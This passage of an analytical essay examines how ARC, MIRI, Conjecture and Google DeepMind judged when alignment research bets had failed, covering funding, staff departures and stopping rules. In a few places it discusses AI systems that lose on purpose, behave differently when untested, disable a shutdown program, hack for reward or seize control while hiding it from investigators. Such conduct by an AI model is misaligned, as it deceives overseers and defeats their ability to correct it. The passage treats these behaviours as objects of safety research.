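| Estimated average | 0.04 | About 0.00000004 |
| Implied share of numbers with an even number of factors | 52% | About 50.000002% |

If the values behave like independent coin tosses, the true average will typically lie about 0.00003 from zero, while an estimate from a sample of 1,000 will typically be off by about 0.03. The mechanistic estimate is then roughly a thousand times more accurate for the same amount of checking. A mechanistic estimate can also use randomly chosen numbers, as long as it doesn't rely on their being representative.

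The method fails badly if its assumptions are wrong. Suppose every number were +1. After 1,000 checks, sampling would correctly give an average of 1, while the mechanistic estimate would still be about 0.000001. Someone would have to notice the pattern and supply it to the estimator as what ARC calls advice. In Winer's actual example, mathematicians have proved that the values balance out but not that they are independent. ARC accepts that such assumptions can fail and claims only that, whenever one does, there is an argument that would repair the estimate. The method's success therefore depends on finding the right advice, which is easy when everything is random and may be very hard for a trained network.

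### Results on random and trained networks

ARC's best results so far are for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a basic kind of neural network built from successive layers of neurons. The goal is to estimate the network's average output when its inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. Sampling would do this by running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. ARC's method, cumulant propagation, instead starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it, without running the network on any inputs.

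For a single neuron this is a short calculation. Suppose the neuron receives two independent Gaussian inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and weights them by 3 and 4. The weighted sum is also Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 3² + 4² = 25. If the neuron outputs this sum when it is positive and zero otherwise, its average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Later layers are harder because their inputs are no longer Gaussian or independent. The method therefore tracks cumulants, a series of statistics that starts with the mean and variance and continues with finer features of a distribution's shape. Tracking more of them takes longer but usually gives a better estimate.

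*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a theorem about this approach, but the estimate has to be accurate only on average over random weights, and only in the limit as the layers become very wide. The result is strong evidence for the matching sampling principle in the setting where ARC stated it, but weak evidence about the models that worry alignment researchers, because training gives those models structure that random weights lack.

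ARC's methods now also match sampling on several problems that involve expectations of random products, and ARC has described preliminary progress on trained two-layer MLPs. With the contest platform AIcrowd, it also launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge, which invites outsiders to improve on its algorithms for random MLPs. The challenge is limited to the part of ARC's plan that already works best, but the organizers can measure an entry's error, whereas in the 2022 ELK contest ARC had to judge whether an argument succeeded.

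A better test of the whole plan is AlgZoo, a collection of very small models that ARC trained on simple tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list. One has only 432 parameters. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano said that ARC could not yet fully explain even the simplest networks, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be "a huge milestone". He didn't think other interpretability methods could explain them either.

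In the same discussion, one reader claimed to have already calculated the accuracy of several AlgZoo models exactly from their weights, including 95.3% for the one with 432 parameters. The reader posted a summary written by an AI model but kept the code private, so others could not yet check the result.

### What ARC has not yet worked out

Winer described the process ARC hopes to have eventually. A program would monitor a model during training and record each structure as it forms. It would turn these records into advice for a mechanistic estimator, which would estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe. Developers would then train the model until that estimate was acceptably small. The monitoring has to happen during training because most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that studying the finished code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and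 outputs. If a network's weights could be scrambled in this way, an analysis that began after training could not uncover how the network works.

Several parts of this process do not exist yet. Winer wrote that ARC did not fully understand any non-trivial problem involving structure. He said good simple examples would be a huge win and continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag". ARC had spent very little time on real-world data, though it had recently reduced that problem to a series of bounded technical questions. He thought the most neglected part of the agenda was the question of what a model should be aligned to.

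ARC had mostly set aside mechanistic anomaly detection. Winer wrote that nobody had turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture, let alone produced serious evidence for it. He could not explain how it would work and doubted that any of his colleagues could, although many of them still thought it possible. He was speaking for himself, but his account supports Matolcsi's third objection. Matolcsi doubted that there was a dividing line between usual and unusual causes, and ARC had not found one.

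Christiano suggested another way to detect deception, which does not require deciding what counts as an unusual cause. Developers would use the estimator on a question with a definite answer, such as whether a chess program will win. If the program sometimes loses on purpose, the estimator would give a lower probability of winning in those games, though it would never report that the losses are deliberate. For a more dangerous system, developers might estimate how likely they would be to find something horribly wrong if they investigated. That probability should jump when the system begins to seize control.

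This would fail if the system could prevent every investigation from finding anything, which is the same problem as with the faked footage. Christiano thought reliable answers to such questions would still give ARC most of what it wants. But he accepted that ARC would eventually need a way to refer to the cause of its observations, such as the diamond itself, and said his ideas about that were far from complete.

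Another reader doubted that any analysis of a network could be enough, because alignment depends on what people want, what they misunderstand and how an action turns out. The same computation could be helpful in one setting and harmful in another. This does not prevent ARC from estimating the probability of a well-defined disaster, but it does mean that people would still have to decide which outcomes to ask about.

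### Christiano's odds and time limit

By early August 2026, Christiano had announced his return and planned to spend most of the next six months on ARC's research agenda. His estimate of about 10% applies to ARC meeting all of a demanding set of goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. ARC would have to find explanations for trained models automatically and efficiently, and extend the method to models trained on real-world data. It would also have to use the explanations to answer questions that sampling cannot, including how a model behaves in unfamiliar conditions.

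He gave no probability that ARC would recognize a failure within 6 to 12 months, or roughly between February and August 2027. He did name one condition for dropping a particular method, which is that the compute it needs grows faster than the compute needed to train the model it explains. ARC could check this on small models of increasing size, long before it could explain a large one.

Christiano's public estimates stayed about the same that autumn. In October, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, he put ARC's chance of success closer to 10% than 50%, and said its work probably would not fundamentally change people's ability to control AI. In late November, Wiblin introduced him as the leader of a theoretical backup plan for alignment (Christiano and Wiblin). On 12 November, Winer's June post was still the newest on ARC's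 site, so ARC had not announced there that the bet had succeeded or failed.

However, the time limit became more pressing. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview by Patel (2026), Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance that developers would build superintelligence within a year if they did not slow down. The systems ARC hopes to align could then arrive at about the same time that ARC judges its own methods.

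### Whether the new tests postponed a verdict

A skeptic could see ARC's changes as a series of postponements. ARC wanted a formal language for heuristic arguments, then set that project aside. It made anomaly detection its strategy for ELK, then later set that aside too. After its rare-output method performed worse than importance sampling, its most prominent results came from random networks, where the baseline was plain sampling, which is easier to beat. Random networks also have no hidden aims to discover. On this reading, ARC kept moving from problems on which it was stuck to problems on which it could report progress, and never put its central bet to a test it could fail.

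The change of baseline is easier to defend than the skeptic allows, because ARC also made the rules stricter for its own methods. Activation extrapolation used activations from sample inputs and assumed that unseen ones would follow the same pattern. Under Winer's rule, ARC's methods can't make that assumption. Matching plain sampling without it differs from matching it with ordinary statistics, and is closer to what ARC would need for a model that behaves differently when nobody is testing it. Mathematicians also often solve the random case of a problem before the structured one, so starting with the random case is not in itself a sign of evasion.

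ARC has also given up an excuse it had in 2025, when it could have described almost any behavior it failed to explain as an empirical regularity. It now says that it should be able to fully explain a network that finds the second-largest number in a list. Such a network depends on no facts about the outside world, so ARC could not use that excuse if it failed. This makes the current bet easier to refute than ARC's 2021 forecast of progress on ELK.

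The new tests are therefore an improvement, but so far ARC has passed them mainly on networks with little structure to explain. Its riskier claim is that finding explanations for trained networks is tractable, and success on random networks is little evidence of that. The AlgZoo models are a better test because they are trained, and they are small enough that a lack of computing power would be unlikely to explain a failure. But ARC has not said how many of them it must explain, how accurately or by when. Winer described a kind of failure that would worry him but gave no date, while Christiano gave a time limit but didn't say what ARC had to achieve within it. Combining the two would make a clear test, for example that ARC should fully explain at least one trained AlgZoo model by August 2027. Without such a commitment, ARC could treat another year without an explanation as a delay rather than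 a failure, as MIRI did in 2019.

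## Whether funders or departing staff forced the changes

Researchers at all four organizations explained their decisions mostly by how the research was going. The changes could also have happened because a funder lost patience or the people doing the work left. Dates give a first test, because if a grant ended or a researcher left after a decision, that probably didn't cause it. An earlier event may have been a cause, but the order alone doesn't prove it.

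This test works best for MIRI. Its main funder, Open Philanthropy, published its reasons for each grant, and MIRI published its spending and reserves.

### Open Philanthropy's review of 2016

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years. MIRI's budget was then about $2 million a year, and the grant would have let it hire four to six more full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy first reviewed five papers or results that MIRI considered its best from the previous 18 months, all on agent foundations. Its reviewers included four technical advisers, among them Christiano and Dario Amodei, and it commissioned reviews from eight academics. Daniel Dewey, one of its program officers, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

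With one exception, the reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers generally doubted that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial for reducing the risks of AI. They thought the work especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

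The review had limits. MIRI had predicted that even if it had made real progress, the reviewers would probably not be impressed without longer discussions than they had time for. Logical induction was still unpublished, and MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it. Open Philanthropy had also asked for work by newer staff, to learn what an additional researcher would contribute.

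Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. It thought any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year was defensible, and it chose this amount to show that it saw substantial value in MIRI but did not endorse it strongly enough to meet all its funding needs. It expected to reconsider the grant in two years. To renew it, Open Philanthropy would probably need a clearer case that agent foundations mattered, impressive results from the new machine-learning agenda, or another kind of benefit.

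In 2017, MIRI reduced its work on the machine-learning agenda and started a program that outsiders could not examine. If it had been following its funder's wishes, it would have put more effort into machine learning and made its work easier to judge. The small grant may have limited how many people MIRI could hire, but it does not explain this change in direction.

### Larger grants despite the same doubts

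Open Philanthropy went on to give MIRI much more.

| Open Philanthropy's grant to MIRI | Amount | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | $0.5 million |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | $1.25 million |
| February 2019, increased that November | $2,652,500 | Two years | $1.3 million |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | $3.9 million |

The periods overlap, so MIRI's yearly income from Open Philanthropy was sometimes higher than the last column suggests.

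Open Philanthropy first increased its funding for MIRI mainly because of one person's opinion. According to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*, a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had written a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy was still skeptical of MIRI's research overall because of its advisers' views, but it was now more confident that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It had also made several other grants in the field, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach.

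Open Philanthropy aimed to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget. MIRI told its supporters that the grant might grow if MIRI could use more money well, but only if other donors provided at least half of its funding. This condition gave MIRI a reason to keep other donors interested, but it left the choice of research to MIRI.

Other income was growing too. MIRI raised $2.29 million in 2016, up from $1.58 million in 2015. *MIRI's July 2017 Newsletter* (2017), which the Future of Life Institute reposted, announced MIRI's largest gift to date, $1.01 million from an investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. That December, MIRI passed the last of its three fundraising targets. So the machine-learning agenda lost priority in a year when MIRI could afford more research than before.

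Open Philanthropy still had doubts about MIRI's research when it made its next two grants, but it increased its support anyway. It wrote in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* that it saw the basic arguments for and against supporting MIRI much as it had before, and that a committee's combined judgments had set the amount. It gave the same explanation for the 2020 grant.

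All four grants were for general support, which a nonprofit can usually spend on whatever work it thinks best. MIRI could therefore stop work on its 2017 research directions without giving up the money.

### Money in the year the program failed

MIRI (2020) announced the largest of these grants in April. Together with what remained of the 2019 grant, it provided $4.38 million a year for two years, roughly 60% of MIRI's expected budgets. MIRI wrote that it was in an unexpectedly good position to expand its research team. Eight months later, Soares said the program had largely failed.

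The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative gave MIRI $300,000, half of what MIRI had estimated. The missing $300,000 was about 4% of MIRI's spending that year, too little to force it to abandon its largest program.

In its December update, MIRI listed its support for the year as $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from others. The total of about $6.4 million was roughly $1 million less than MIRI expected to spend. The shortfall could have encouraged some caution, but MIRI attributed its unexpectedly high spending largely to the pandemic. The Open Philanthropy grant also covered 2021, when MIRI expected to spend $6–7.5 million.

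MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter. It said it had already received strong support, and it wanted to wait until its plans were more solid before making a case to donors. MIRI put off asking for money because it no longer had a research program to describe, so the research affected the fundraising.

Donors continued to support MIRI after it admitted the failure. MIRI announced two cryptocurrency gifts, together worth nearly $20 million, in *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021). An anonymous investor gave $15.6 million, of which MIRI could spend no more than $2.5 million a year until 2025. Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, gave about $4.4 million.

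The anonymous investor had also given MIRI $1.01 million in 2017, the year the private program began, and gave about 15 times as much after MIRI's leaders had lost hope in the program. The donor may have trusted the people at MIRI more than any particular line of research, or may have had more cryptocurrency to give. The larger gift came too late to influence the decision, and MIRI did not lose its largest donor by admitting failure.

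### MIRI's finances and the turn to policy

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) said the team was growing again and planned to raise money that year. Two months later, MIRI announced that its agent foundations researchers would leave. A shortage of money does not seem to explain the departures, since by December MIRI expected to end the year with $16 million, enough for just over two years. It had spent less than planned and its investments had done well, so it cancelled the fundraiser.

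MIRI could therefore have kept paying the team. Hosting the researchers with separate, restricted funding instead would have left its reserves free for other work, so money may have mattered in how MIRI compared its options. But this would have been a choice about priorities. MIRI was hiring for communications and governance in the same year.

The researchers had more immediate money problems. Abram Demski wrote that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet secured funding, and he invited readers to support him through Patreon. Some of the group later joined a new team at Resolution. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen announced that he would work with Demski, Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni on research in the spirit of MIRI's old team. These researchers clearly had not lost hope in agent foundations, but MIRI's leaders had, and MIRI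 gave that as the reason for the separation.

Policy work might still have appealed to MIRI because donors could understand it more easily. In December 2024, MIRI wrote that the argument for its new strategy was much simpler and less technical than the argument for its old research. But in the same post, it said it did not know how many of the people who had funded its alignment research in 2019 would pay for communications and policy. If too few did, it would have to change its plans drastically. MIRI had begun the new strategy in 2023 without having run a fundraiser since 2019, so its leaders committed to it before they knew what donors thought.

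At first MIRI relied mostly on earlier gifts. It expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 and have $10 million left at the end of the year, according to *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*. It asked donors for $6 million. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that MIRI raised $3.4 million, of which $1.8 million came from about 350 donors and $1.6 million came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund as matching funds. Previous donors gave 62% of that $1.8 million, so at least some old supporters accepted the new strategy.

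MIRI then received $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. With the fundraiser, these gifts roughly tripled its reserves. They arrived about two years after MIRI announced it would prioritize policy, so they do not explain that change. They could help make it permanent, since MIRI said the money would let it hire and carry out ambitious plans with more confidence.

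### Conjecture, ARC and Google DeepMind

Conjecture said openly that money was one reason it built products. It began building them in late 2022, about the time it judged its first research program a disappointment.

Investors could not order Conjecture to change direction, because the founders had kept complete control. But a company that needs customers has a reason to prefer research that could become a product. Cognitive emulation fitted that need better than the study of polytopes, because businesses would be more likely to pay for a system that reads contracts reliably in steps people can check than for a new way to divide up a neural network's inputs.

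Money could plausibly have influenced Conjecture's choice of cognitive emulation, but this is not established. Conjecture's published reasons were about alignment, and they could be sincere even if the founders also saw a commercial use for the idea.

ARC's changes of method would not have saved it much money, because each method mainly needed theorists' time. When Christiano announced his return in 2026, in *Returning to ARC*, he advertised for researchers, a chief of staff and someone to lead the automation of ARC's work. He mentioned funding only in a list of tasks that the chief of staff would take over from him. He had little reason to dwell on financial worries in a recruiting post, but he expected ARC to grow rapidly.

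Google DeepMind's team depends on the company that employs it. The team says it made its own decision, and the published experiments can explain that decision without a commercial motive.

Google's interests could still have influenced the team. Investigating why Gemini disabled a shutdown program is more obviously useful to the company than explaining every part of a small model. A team that wanted practical evidence and a manager who wanted help with current products could both have favored the change. The team's technical reasons do not show whether managers encouraged it, or whether Google would have paid for several more years of ambitious reverse-engineering. Google did release Gemma Scope 2 after the team changed its goal, so it had not withdrawn all support for autoencoders.

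### Departures in date order

Staff departures can affect a research bet even when money is plentiful, particularly if only a few people understand the work. The table lists the most important departures beside the decisions closest to them.

| Who left or returned | When | Nearest decision | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and LaVictoire leave MIRI | By July 2017 | MIRI reduces its work on the machine-learning agenda, 2017 | Unclear; MIRI announced the departures first |
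| Some staff of MIRI's private program leave | Around December 2020 | MIRI gives up the program, December 2020 | The decision, by MIRI's account |
| The agent foundations team leaves MIRI | End of June 2024 | MIRI stops supporting the team, June 2024 | The decision |
| Christiano leaves ARC for the US government | By June 2024 | ARC adopts the matching sampling principle, about 2025 | His departure |
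| Matolcsi leaves ARC | By 2025 | ARC adopts the matching sampling principle, about 2025 | Unclear |
| Christiano returns to ARC | By August 2026 | ARC adopts the matching sampling principle, about 2025 | The decision |

The 2017 departures are the most plausible cause, because two of the machine-learning agenda's authors left. But MIRI was not short of researchers overall, since four joined as the two left, and it had already hired two of the four by April. If the departures weakened the agenda, it was because MIRI lost two people who knew that work well and chose to hire others with different interests.

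The departures also do not explain why MIRI began its private research. MIRI announced the first of that work in April 2017, in a post that also described what Taylor was then studying, so she was still on the research team when MIRI decided to explore the new directions. She could have left because of them, although MIRI did not say so.

The sequence is clearer for 2020, because MIRI described the departures as a result of its change of direction. MIRI also recalled in 2025 that its team had been at its largest in 2020, so the program did not end for lack of people. One or two especially important researchers may still have lost interest before the announcement, but this would be hard to separate from the leaders' own loss of interest, since the same disappointing results could have caused both.

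The agent foundations researchers left in 2024 because MIRI stopped supporting them. They could not have caused that decision by leaving, though they might have influenced it during the months of discussion beforehand.

Christiano left ARC before an important change in its plan. By June 2024 he had become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, according to MIRI's newsletter. About a year later, ARC built its plan around the matching sampling principle. His departure may have given the remaining researchers more freedom to reshape the agenda, but the order of events doesn't show that it did. ARC had chosen heuristic explanations while he was there, and the principle is a more precise version of the same bet.

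The restatement probably influenced Christiano's return, since the more testable plan was part of his case for working there. His return did not cause the restatement, because the principle was already in place. He still works for the government one day a week, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Matolcsi's case is harder to classify because the introduction to his series of posts, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, does not say when he left. His departure did not end ARC's bet, though his criticism may have contributed to its later changes of position. His former colleagues knew about the same problems and could have reached the same conclusions without him.

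Staff departures probably didn't end Conjecture's first program. The company criticized its own results in November 2022 and announced cognitive emulation in February 2023, when it was still growing. Interpretability researchers who left later that year did so after the company had chosen another main project. Their departures could have made the old work harder to resume.

A change of staff is unlikely to explain the change at Google DeepMind, because researchers who had worked on autoencoders also took part in the tests that counted against the method.

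### Why organizations may understate money

A research group has good reason not to say that money determined what it studied, because donors want to support work that researchers believe in and may lose confidence in a group that seems to choose its beliefs to please them. Several of MIRI's explanations of its strategy appeared in posts that also asked for donations, so MIRI had to be honest enough to keep supporters' trust while sounding optimistic enough to raise money.

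Funders' accounts are not fully independent either. MIRI staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's pages about the 2016, 2019 and 2020 grants before publication. The 2016 page is still very critical, but the review could have affected smaller details.

Funders can also influence research without refusing a grant. Researchers may avoid proposing a project because they expect nobody to pay for it, which leaves no rejection or budget cut for outsiders to find. MIRI's remark that its policy strategy might be easier to fund shows that its leaders thought about funding prospects, and they may already have done so in 2023, before they chose the strategy.

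Funders' influence is hardest to rule out when an organization chooses a new direction, because several projects may seem equally promising and funding can determine which one it picks. It is a weaker explanation for MIRI's 2020 decision, because MIRI had just received its largest grant, could spend it on any research, and had no replacement program that donors might have preferred.

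## Why some bets ended within months and others lasted for years

The tests each team could run help explain how long it took to decide whether its bet had failed. Money and departing staff explain few of these decisions and even less about their timing. A failed test counts against a research bet only to the extent that a good bet would have passed it. Google DeepMind's team had tests that a good bet should often pass, while MIRI's researchers had almost none.

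### How many failures it takes to reject a bet

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a bet has a 30% chance of being sound, meaning that the research can eventually do what the team hopes. If the bet is sound, each test succeeds half the time. If it is unsound, every test fails. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that the bet is sound after n failures and no successes:

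P(sound | n failures) = p(1 − s)ⁿ / [p(1 − s)ⁿ + (1 − p)]

Here p is the starting probability and s is the chance that a sound bet passes any one test. After three failures the result is

0.3 × 0.5³ / (0.3 × 0.5³ + 0.7) = 0.0375 / 0.7375 ≈ 0.05

Three failures therefore lower the probability that the bet is sound from 30% to about 5%. If a sound bet passes only one test in ten, the same drop takes twenty failures.

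| Failures in a row | If a sound bet passes half its tests | If a sound bet passes one test in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 18% | 28% |
| 3 | 5% | 24% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 13% |
| 20 | Under 0.0001% | 5% |

The time each test takes widens the gap. A team whose tests take two weeks and usually reveal a sound bet can lower its confidence in a bet from 30% to 5% in six weeks. The same drop would take twenty years if each test took a year and rarely revealed a sound bet.

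The formula also holds only if the failures are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the team has made a basic mistake that would make even a sound bet fail every test. The probability that the bet is sound then never falls below about 11%, however many tests the team fails. Only people who don't share the mistake could lower it further. MIRI was in this position in 2020, when Soares could not tell whether the theory or his team's execution was at fault.

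### How long each line of research lasted

| Line of research | How long it lasted | What counted, or could count, as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Conjecture's first program | Eight months | Too little progress toward solving alignment |
| ARC's first proposals for ELK | Under a year | A counterexample on paper |
| MIRI's machine-learning agenda | About a year | Slow progress on the problems |
| Google DeepMind's main work on sparse autoencoders | A little over a year | Losing to simpler methods |
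| MIRI's 2017 research directions | About three years | The leaders' loss of hope in unpublished work |
| Conjecture's cognitive emulation | Three years, until the company closed | No published test |
| ARC's aim of solving ELK | Five years so far | Being unable to explain small trained networks |
| MIRI's agent foundations | Ten years | The leaders' belief that results would come too late |

At MIRI, Conjecture and ARC, the same leaders gave up some lines of research quickly and kept others for years, so their patience or stubbornness cannot fully explain how long a bet lasted.

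Google DeepMind's comparison with linear probes was close to the easy case in the example, because the test needed few resources and the team had expected the autoencoders to win. The slow part came earlier, when the team measured its progress mainly by reconstruction error. The researchers later doubted that they could have decided with any confidence without testing the autoencoders on practical tasks.

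MIRI's private research was closer to the hard case. Soares had said that such work can go years between large results, so one disappointing year was weak evidence against it. With the invented numbers, three bad years would still leave a 24% chance that the bet was sound. If those numbers are roughly right, the lack of results alone does not explain why he and Yudkowsky lost hope. They probably also relied on unpublished details of the work and on their sense that time was running out.

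A single counterexample is enough for ARC to reject a proposal, but it is almost no evidence that the aim is unachievable. Even if ELK has a solution, most attempts to find it will fail, so ARC could reject one proposal after another without becoming much less hopeful.

Conjecture's first program ended fastest, and on the weakest evidence. Even a sound program would probably have failed its eight-month test, so failing it should have changed the company's confidence very little. The quick ending is better explained by a demanding standard, and perhaps by its founders already preferring another idea.

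### Four other explanations

A precisely stated bet should be easier to reject, but precision only partly explains how long these bets lasted. Google DeepMind's team made a definite prediction and gave up soon after it failed, while MIRI's vaguer hope for "more exciting results" allowed another year of work. ARC's exact proposals failed quickly, but it kept pursuing its loosely stated aim. Conjecture's first program, however, was as vague as any of these and ended within months. A vague bet leaves its leaders free to stop whenever they like, so it may end very early or very late. A precise bet is easier to reject only if someone tests it. Conjecture stated fairly clear conditions for a cognitive emulation in 2023, then worked on the idea for three years without publicly testing a system against them.

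Outside scrutiny seems to have had little effect on how quickly the bets ended. ARC published its proposals and the objections to them, and its bet is still going after five years. MIRI's agent foundations research was also mostly public, and Open Philanthropy's reviewers were unimpressed by it in 2016, eight years before MIRI stopped supporting the team. Conjecture ended its first program before its anonymous critics wrote about it, and Google DeepMind's team ran the decisive test itself. Openness may still have improved the research. ARC changed its position on two of Matolcsi's main objections, whereas nobody outside MIRI could suggest fixes for its 2017 directions.

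People may also give up an idea more slowly if they invented it. This fits MIRI fairly well. Soares and Yudkowsky helped create both agent foundations, which lasted ten years, and the 2017 directions, which lasted three. The machine-learning agenda lost priority within about a year. Yudkowsky was one of its four authors, but only the other three planned to spend most of their time on it. The pattern also fits Google DeepMind, whose team had improved sparse autoencoders but not invented them, and Christiano, who is still pursuing a problem he helped define. It fits Conjecture less well, because the founders had built the company around the program they gave up after eight months. ARC's researchers also routinely reject their own proposals, so people can judge their own ideas harshly when their method requires them to look for faults.

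Knowledge could also explain the same pattern. People usually invent ideas in the areas they consider most promising, and they may keep working on those ideas because they understand reasons for hope that others have missed. MIRI's leaders could have persisted because of pride, knowledge, or both.

A team also changes direction more easily if its members can use their skills elsewhere. Google DeepMind's researchers argued that their experience of altering a model's activations, investigating strange behavior and testing competing hypotheses would be useful well beyond reverse-engineering. The team could change its goal without replacing its members. Conjecture's engineers had built general software for running language models that was also useful for its products. At MIRI, by contrast, some people left in 2020 because the abandoned work had suited them particularly well.

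Changing subjects can put even good researchers at a disadvantage. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) finds this disadvantage across fields, career stages and funding conditions. Google DeepMind's team made a short move, to different questions about the same kind of model. MIRI's move from mathematics to policy was much longer and needed different staff. But the difficulty of changing subjects does not explain why ARC persisted. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says he passed up many other options, including more work advising governments and AI developers.

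No single explanation fits all four organizations, and with so few cases even a perfect fit would be weak evidence. If coin flips decided which organizations had each of five attributes unrelated to speed, there would be about a 28% chance that at least one attribute would belong to every quick organization and no slow one. The explanation based on how informative the tests were is better supported, because it also explains why the same organization gave up some ideas quickly and kept others.

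### Why short timelines led to opposite decisions

All four organizations thought AGI might arrive soon, so short timelines alone cannot explain why some stopped and others continued. The effect of short timelines depended on what each organization wanted the research to achieve.

MIRI in 2020 and Google DeepMind's team in 2025 both wanted work that would be useful in time for the first dangerous systems. MIRI concluded that its research was too slow for that. Google DeepMind's researchers gave extra weight to scenarios with short timelines because they thought those were the most important to influence. They also thought those scenarios were easier to study, since today's models would resemble the dangerous ones.

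In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano starts from the same shortage of time but concludes that researchers should do as much of the thinking as they can now. If existing alignment methods break down, people will need another approach, and even a successful effort to slow AI development would probably gain them months or years. He thinks a four-year delay is less likely than not, even after dramatic evidence of danger. The delay would also be chaotic, with much of people's attention on immediate threats. AI systems might produce conceptual research that looked good but was unreliable, and people might struggle to check unfamiliar AI-written solutions quickly enough to use them.

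Christiano doubted that researchers would learn much by waiting to see how existing methods fail, though some might object that the failure would show them what to fix. He thought a model that hacks into a company to get a reward could differ from one that tries to take over a government mainly in how capable it is. He also considered his 2016 description of future AI a good description of AI in 2026, and he expected the changes between present systems and broadly superhuman ones to be, if anything, smaller than the changes of those ten years. One forecast, judged by the person who made it, is modest support for this view, but it does weaken the claim that nobody can prepare in advance.

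Even if a backup is worth pursuing, Christiano gives ARC only about a 10% chance of finishing one. Unfinished theory might still give later researchers a head start. Christiano also hopes AI could speed up the work, which is help MIRI did not have in 2020. But the same progress in AI brings the deadline closer, and his worry about unreliable conceptual research also applies to the AI systems ARC uses.

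Christiano and Google DeepMind's team disagree less about the field as a whole than their choices suggest. *Returning to ARC* says in a footnote that the large majority of alignment work should aim at scientific understanding, and only a little at the most promising fundamentally new methods. If he is right, most teams should not copy ARC, but a few should keep working on slow ideas that most others have good reason to avoid.

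### Experiments on people who stay with a failing choice

Escalation of commitment is organizational researchers' term for putting more resources into a failing course of action. Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, tested whether people do this more when they made the original choice themselves. He had 240 business students play an executive at a company with falling earnings. Some students chose whether the company's consumer or industrial products would get $10 million in extra development money, while others read that someone else had chosen. All of them then learned how both kinds of product had performed over five years, and divided another $20 million between the two. Students put far more money into a failing product if they had chosen it themselves.

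Later results are less consistent. In *Escalation of Commitment Is Independent of Numeracy and Cognitive Reflection*, Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) repeated the exercise in Polish and analyzed the answers of 365 people, a sample about 50% larger than Staw's. Participants gave more money to products that had succeeded, and who had made the first choice had no detectable effect. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw's findings.

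Staw had asked the students who made the first decision to justify it briefly. Białek and colleagues left this step out of their Polish study because they thought that writing a justification could affect the result in other ways. If explaining a choice makes people more attached to it, the omission could help explain why the two studies got different results. Alignment organizations publish long arguments for their bets, so they may be closer to Staw's students in this respect. Neither study tested whether explaining a choice has this effect.

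Responsibility is also only one possible reason people persist with a failing course. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) combined earlier research on many such reasons. Reputation may be another. In *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) concluded from three experiments with 3,888 people that others trust decision makers more for sticking with a failing course. A research leader might therefore persist to look reliable. The four cases show little sign of this pressure. Readers praised Conjecture's harsh review of itself, and MIRI received its largest donation after admitting failure.

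One remedy is to let someone other than the original decision maker decide whether to continue. *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions for the Management of Escalation*, by Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, studied this in a working organization and found conditional support. At all four alignment organizations, people who had led or carried out the research also judged whether it had failed. Google DeepMind's team recommends the milder step of discussing a project with someone outside it when its trial period ends.

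These studies are a weak guide to the four cases. Staw's students could see which product was losing money, whereas a research leader often cannot tell whether an idea is failing or just needs more time. The students also had no special knowledge of the products. In the experiments, further investment in the failing product counts as a mistake, but a research idea that is unlikely to succeed may deserve more work if success would be valuable enough. Christiano could therefore be right to continue even if he accepted that ARC will probably fail.

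The cases are also a biased sample, because they include only organizations that made their decisions public. A group that quietly dropped a bet after a month, or continued for ten years without reviewing it, would leave little evidence. The four histories show that inventors sometimes give up their own ideas, but not how often they keep pursuing them for too long.

### Rules for stopping research projects

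Evidence from real research funding is closer to the problem these teams faced. The Advanced Research Projects Agency – Energy (ARPA-E), part of the US Department of Energy, lets its staff end, shrink or expand a project after work has begun. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, used the agency's internal data to study how staff used these powers. Staff changed projects often, especially their timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong. Projects with a shortened timeline or a reduced budget were less likely to produce short-term research outputs than other projects that ended up a similar size.

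Goldstein and Kearney concluded that active management can make research funding more productive if the funder is also willing to take large risks at the start. The reduced projects produced less, which suggests that staff had picked out weak ones, although the cuts may also have disrupted the work. The comparison does not show whether any of those projects would have succeeded later, which a theorist would most want to know before accepting such a rule.

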